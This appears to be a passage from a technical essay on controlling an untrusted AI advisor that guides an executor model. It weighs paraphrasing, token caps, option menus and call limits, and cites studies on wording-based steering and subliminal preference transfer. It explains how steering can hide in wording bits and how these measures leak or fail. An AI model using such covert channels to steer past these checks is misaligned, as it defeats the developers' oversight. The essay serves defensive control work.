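
Suppose the advisor can make 8 different recommendations and can phrase each one in 1,024 ways. That gives 8,192 possible messages, or 13 bits. Three bits encode the recommendation and ten encode the wording. An ideal paraphraser writes a new message using only the recommendation, so the ten bits of wording are lost and three remain.

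The general rule is called the data-processing inequality. Let G be the advisor's goal, M its message and M′ the restatement. If the paraphraser knows nothing about the goal except what it reads in M, then

I(G;M′) ≤ I(G;M)

The paraphraser made M′ from M, so M and M′ together reveal no more about the goal than M does alone. M′ therefore can't reveal more about the goal than M does. If the paraphraser also reads the task's transcript, this still holds for a reader who has the transcript, provided the transcript doesn't reveal the goal.

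For a faithful paraphrase, the rule becomes an equation. If C is the recommendation, then

I(G;M′) = I(G;C)

The restatement carries exactly as much information about the goal as C does, because it depends only on C and a reader can work out C from the restatement.

In the example, the remaining three bits may be all the advisor needs. If it wants one of eight database designs and recommends that design by name, the paraphraser passes on the name and the advisor has as much control as before. The paraphraser reduces the advisor's control only if the advisor was also using the wording to send information. With a code that the executor understood, the advisor could have used the 13 bits to select any of 1,024 designs, but with the remaining three it can choose among only eight.

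The inequality limits how much the restatement can reveal about the goal, but not how much harm it can do. A careless paraphraser could turn "delete the old tables after the backup finishes" into "delete the old tables and back up", which could lose the data while revealing nothing new about anyone's goal. Rewording can also increase an advisor's control. If the executor misreads a muddled message half the time, a clearer version will get the advisor what it wants more often, because the information was already in the message but the executor often misread it.

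Unlike an ideal paraphraser, a real one tends to keep the order of the points, the approximate length and some of the original terms. If one of the ten bits of wording survives, the advisor has 16 alternatives in each call instead of 8, which adds three bits over three calls. Wording is also not always easy to separate from content. "You could use Postgres" and "you must use Postgres" recommend the same database, but an executor may follow one and ignore the other. A paraphraser that turns both into "use Postgres" makes the tentative version more forceful.

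### Which kind of steering advice relies on

A tester can measure this by running the test with random goals twice, once with the original advice and once with a paraphrase. In the earlier example, the executor built design D in 5% of runs with baseline messages and 90% when the advisor aimed for it. If the figure with paraphrased advice is 85%, nearly all the steering comes from the meaning of the advice. If it is 10%, either nearly all the steering comes from the wording or the paraphraser is dropping the recommendation. The tester can find out which by reading a few of the paraphrases.

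In *How to Train Your Advisor*, the advisors kept most of their effect with new executors, which is indirect evidence that they worked mainly through meaning. For a user who wanted ten-word reviews, the trained advisor asked for "about 8-10 words", and any rewording that keeps that number has the same effect. The task about worked solutions has only four possible preferences, so two bits of meaning are enough to determine what a student should get.

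On several tasks, the advice had a weaker effect with a new executor. Some of the loss may come from wording that suited the original executor, and paraphrasing would remove that wording. But the effect can also shrink because the new executor doesn't need the advice, as with GPT-5 on translation. Paraphrasing the advice for the same executor separates these explanations, because only the wording changes.

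Results are much more mixed for prompts that an automatic search has tuned to one model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested the best prompt found for each of seven models, unchanged, on other models. In 31 of the 49 pairings, the model solved more chess puzzles than it did with a plain instruction. In 16 it solved fewer, and in two it solved the same number. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from its own prompt, but that prompt made five of the seven other models worse. A prompt tuned for a much weaker model helped all seven of the other models it was tried on.

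In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), borrowed prompts were mostly neutral or harmful, changing accuracy by an average of −1.4%. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) reports a larger drop in grammar correction. A prompt tuned for Gemini cut the score of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 50.74 to 23.64, although part of the drop may come from giving Qwen more sentences at a time than it handles well.

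Training an advisor and tuning a prompt both favor whatever raises one model's score, yet the advisor's advice transfers better to other models. One likely reason is that the advisor writes a new message for each task and can include the relevant fact. A fixed prompt has to serve every task, so more of its benefit has to come from general nudges that suit one model's habits. If so, a paraphraser should do little to weaken task-specific advice, and more to weaken phrases that the advisor repeats across tasks.

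### What rewording does to performance

Rewording also affects the executor's work when nobody is trying to steer it. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two 7-billion-parameter models scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower on school science questions when the researchers paraphrased them.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 13 models and checked each paraphrase for changes of meaning. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than 5 points, but for up to 23% of questions, the usual result across the paraphrases differed from the result with the original wording. The average didn't show most of these changes because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

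Some of this may come from imperfect paraphrases. On school maths problems, average accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points for every model, strong or weak, but the majority answer across the paraphrases was nearly as accurate as answers to the original wording. A few faulty paraphrases per question set would produce that pattern. Reviewers checked about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed that 92% to 98% had the same meaning, so some paraphrases may have been faulty. However, Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks didn't change their conclusions.

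Wording mattered most where the model was unsure. With GPT-4.1, the result changed for 3% of school maths problems, nearly all of which it could solve, and for 14% of obscure factual questions, most of which it got wrong. An executor choosing between two equally good databases is probably in a similar position, so a single phrase could decide which one it picks. A paraphraser replaces the advisor's phrase with one the advisor didn't choose, which makes the effect on the choice random but leaves the executor no less sensitive to phrasing.

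*Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (Hristov, 2026) contains the closest test to giving advice in the middle of a task. Agents worked through tasks with several stages, such as choosing a rescue plan within a budget, and a model rewrote their earlier reasoning before they continued. With paraphrases of about the same length as the original, success fell from 68 of 69 runs to 59 of 69. With much shorter versions, tested in a larger set of runs, success went from 165 of 174 to 166 of 174.

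These results don't show that shortening is safer than paraphrasing, because the shorter versions had to pass checks before the agents continued. Of the 72 histories, 14 failed and were excluded, nine of them because the rewrite wasn't faithful. The same model wrote and judged the rewrites, so it may have missed other unfaithful ones. A developer who puts a paraphraser in front of an executor should expect some restatements to be wrong and check them before the executor acts.

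Researchers have mostly measured the influence of wording by training models on thousands of texts. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told a small OpenAI model that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. They discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning or mentioned the animal, then trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. This copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model that had not been told it loved dolphins. The effect was nearly as large when the sentences insulted dolphins.

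So wording can carry a preference that careful readers don't find in the text. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and the same model wrote the paraphrases and learned from them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduces the effect with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a preference for tigers, again through training. An executor that reads one piece of advice gets far less exposure than a model trained on 10,000 texts, and reading doesn't change its weights. The result applies more directly if a developer later trains the executor on old transcripts that contain the advice.

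There is some evidence that rewording weakens this kind of influence. Gisler and colleagues cite Schrodi and colleagues (2025), who found that the student model picked up less of the teacher's preference when its task prompt was a paraphrase of the teacher's prompt.

### Limiting length, choices and calls

Anthropic found that the most effective way to shorten the advice was to add a line to the user's message asking the advisor to keep its guidance under 80 words. The advisor can exceed the limit, so Anthropic suggests asking for about 80% of the true maximum.

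Eighty words are a little over 100 tokens. At about 3 bits a token, they carry around 320 bits, far more than an advisor needs to pick one of eight designs. A tight limit can also make one-sided advice more likely. In the transcription example, 80 words are enough to recommend the cloud provider but may not leave room to mention the in-house model or reasons to prefer it. In its suggested line, Anthropic asks for "a focused starting point, not a comprehensive plan", which is sensible for saving money but gives a reader less to compare.

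Developers can also set a hard cap in tokens. Anthropic tested three settings on a difficult reasoning benchmark, with 40 questions or so for each:

| Cap | Average advisor output, in tokens | Calls cut off |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 4,200 to 5,900 | – |
| 2,048 | About 630 to 840 | About 0% |
| 1,024, the lowest allowed | About 370 to 480 | About 10% |

Anthropic detected no loss of quality, but a sample of 40 can only reveal a large loss. If the executor gets about half the questions right, the margin of error on the difference between two settings is more than 20 percentage points, or somewhat less if both settings used the same questions.

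The cap also counts the advisor's private reasoning, which the executor never sees, together with the text of the advice. The output in the table could therefore have fallen almost entirely because the advisor reasoned less, with the advice staying the same length. On lighter tasks, advice is typically 400 to 700 tokens out of a total of 1,400 to 1,800, so an advisor that did little reasoning could send a longer message under the lowest cap than it normally sends with no cap. The server reports how many tokens remain, so the advisor can plan around the limit.

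To limit the information itself, a developer has to count the tokens that reach the executor or replace free text with a menu of options. The figures below again assume that ordinary prose carries 3 bits per token.

| Limit on one call | Bits that can reach the executor |
|---|---|
| None, typical advice | About 1,200 to 2,100 |
| Cap of 2,048 on reasoning and text | Up to about 6,100 |
| Cap of 1,024 on reasoning and text | Up to about 3,100 |
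| Request for 80 words | About 320, if the advisor complies |
| Menu of 103 entries | 6.7 |
| Menu of 8 entries | 3 |

With a menu, the advisor sends only a number and the developer's software looks up the text. The advisor therefore has no say in the wording, as with an ideal paraphraser. A tester can also try every entry on the executor beforehand, as with the low-bandwidth Oracle. But the advisor still picks the entry, so a menu of eight databases lets it choose the database. A menu blocks only advice that isn't on it, so there is good reason to leave off any entry that would be harmful at the wrong time.

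To write a menu, a developer could collect several hundred pieces of advice from a trusted model, group those that recommend the same thing, and write one entry for each group. Adding a "something else" entry with a space for free text would restore nearly all the bits the menu removed, unless the text goes to a person instead of the executor.

Limiting the number of calls reduces the total amount of advice across a task. Anthropic's tool lets the developer cap calls per turn, but has no cap by default. When the executor reaches the cap, it gets an error message and continues without further advice. To cap calls across a whole conversation, the developer has to count them and remove the tool once the limit is reached. Anthropic's hosted agent service offers neither a call cap nor a token cap.

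Advice generally has less influence when it arrives less often, as *How to Train Your Advisor* notes about longer gaps between messages in software tasks. But going from three calls to one removes less than two-thirds of the influence if the first call matters most, and Anthropic's instructions tell the executor that it does. A call limit mainly helps against steering that builds up over many messages. Reading the advice also works best against that kind of steering, so the two measures overlap, and neither does much about a single early recommendation.

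### How these measures fail

The most common failure of rewording is probably the loss of technical detail. If the advisor writes "8-10 words" and the paraphraser writes "keep it short", the executor might produce 50 words. Under the scoring rule in *How to Train Your Advisor*, a review of the preferred length earns 1, and a 50-word review for someone who wanted ten earns

1 / (1 + 40/10) = 0.2

Hristov warns that rewriting may drop important doubts. An executor given "the service keeps the originals" instead of "I think the service keeps the originals" has less reason to check whether it does. A missing doubt is also harder to notice than a missing number.

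A script can compare the numbers, file names and commands in the original advice and the restatement, and reject a restatement that changes any of them. This preserves those details but also means they are never reworded. For example, a paraphraser told to copy commands exactly would pass on the search command from the software experiments. The developer then needs another check on whatever the paraphraser copies, such as limits on the executor's permissions.

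The tester can check whether a paraphraser loses useful content by running it on advice from a trusted model. If the executor does worse with the reworded version, the paraphraser is damaging good advice. With an untrusted advisor, the same drop might also mean that the paraphraser had removed some steering.

A paraphraser can also introduce its own influence. It chooses the words the executor reads, and if it sees the transcript it may start to improve the advice, which would make it a second advisor. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because it covers only information about the first advisor's goal. The tester can check for such influence by sending the same advice through paraphrasers from two different companies and comparing what the executor builds. With 300 runs for each, a difference of more than about 8 percentage points in the share that end in design D is unlikely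 to be chance, so at least one paraphraser is probably shifting the choice. It is also a reasonable precaution to use a different model for the paraphraser than for the executor, since the experiments with dolphins found the effect between copies of one model.

Shortening can fail in ways that are easier to see. When a token cap cuts off advice, Anthropic's tool adds a notice to the text, and the developer can count how often this happens. The cut removes the end of the message, which may be where the advisor put its warning. When a call limit is too strict, the developer can see executors asking for help after their last permitted call.

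Some tasks need very few words. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts to the minimum that still worked on one model, then tried them on five others. The shortened prompt from Gemma-2-9b worked 96.7% of the time on average, but the one from Qwen-2.5-32b failed on all five. A limit on the advice's length that seems harmless with one executor may therefore be too strict for another, so the developer should test it again after changing models.

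A menu is too coarse if the advisor often finds that no entry fits, or if the executor does no better with the menu than with no advice. The menu needs a "none of these" entry to make the first problem visible. Without one, the advisor has to pick the least bad option, and the log will look normal. For routine software work, 100 entries might cover most of what an advisor recommends, but many customers pay for an advisor to find unusual faults that no menu covers.
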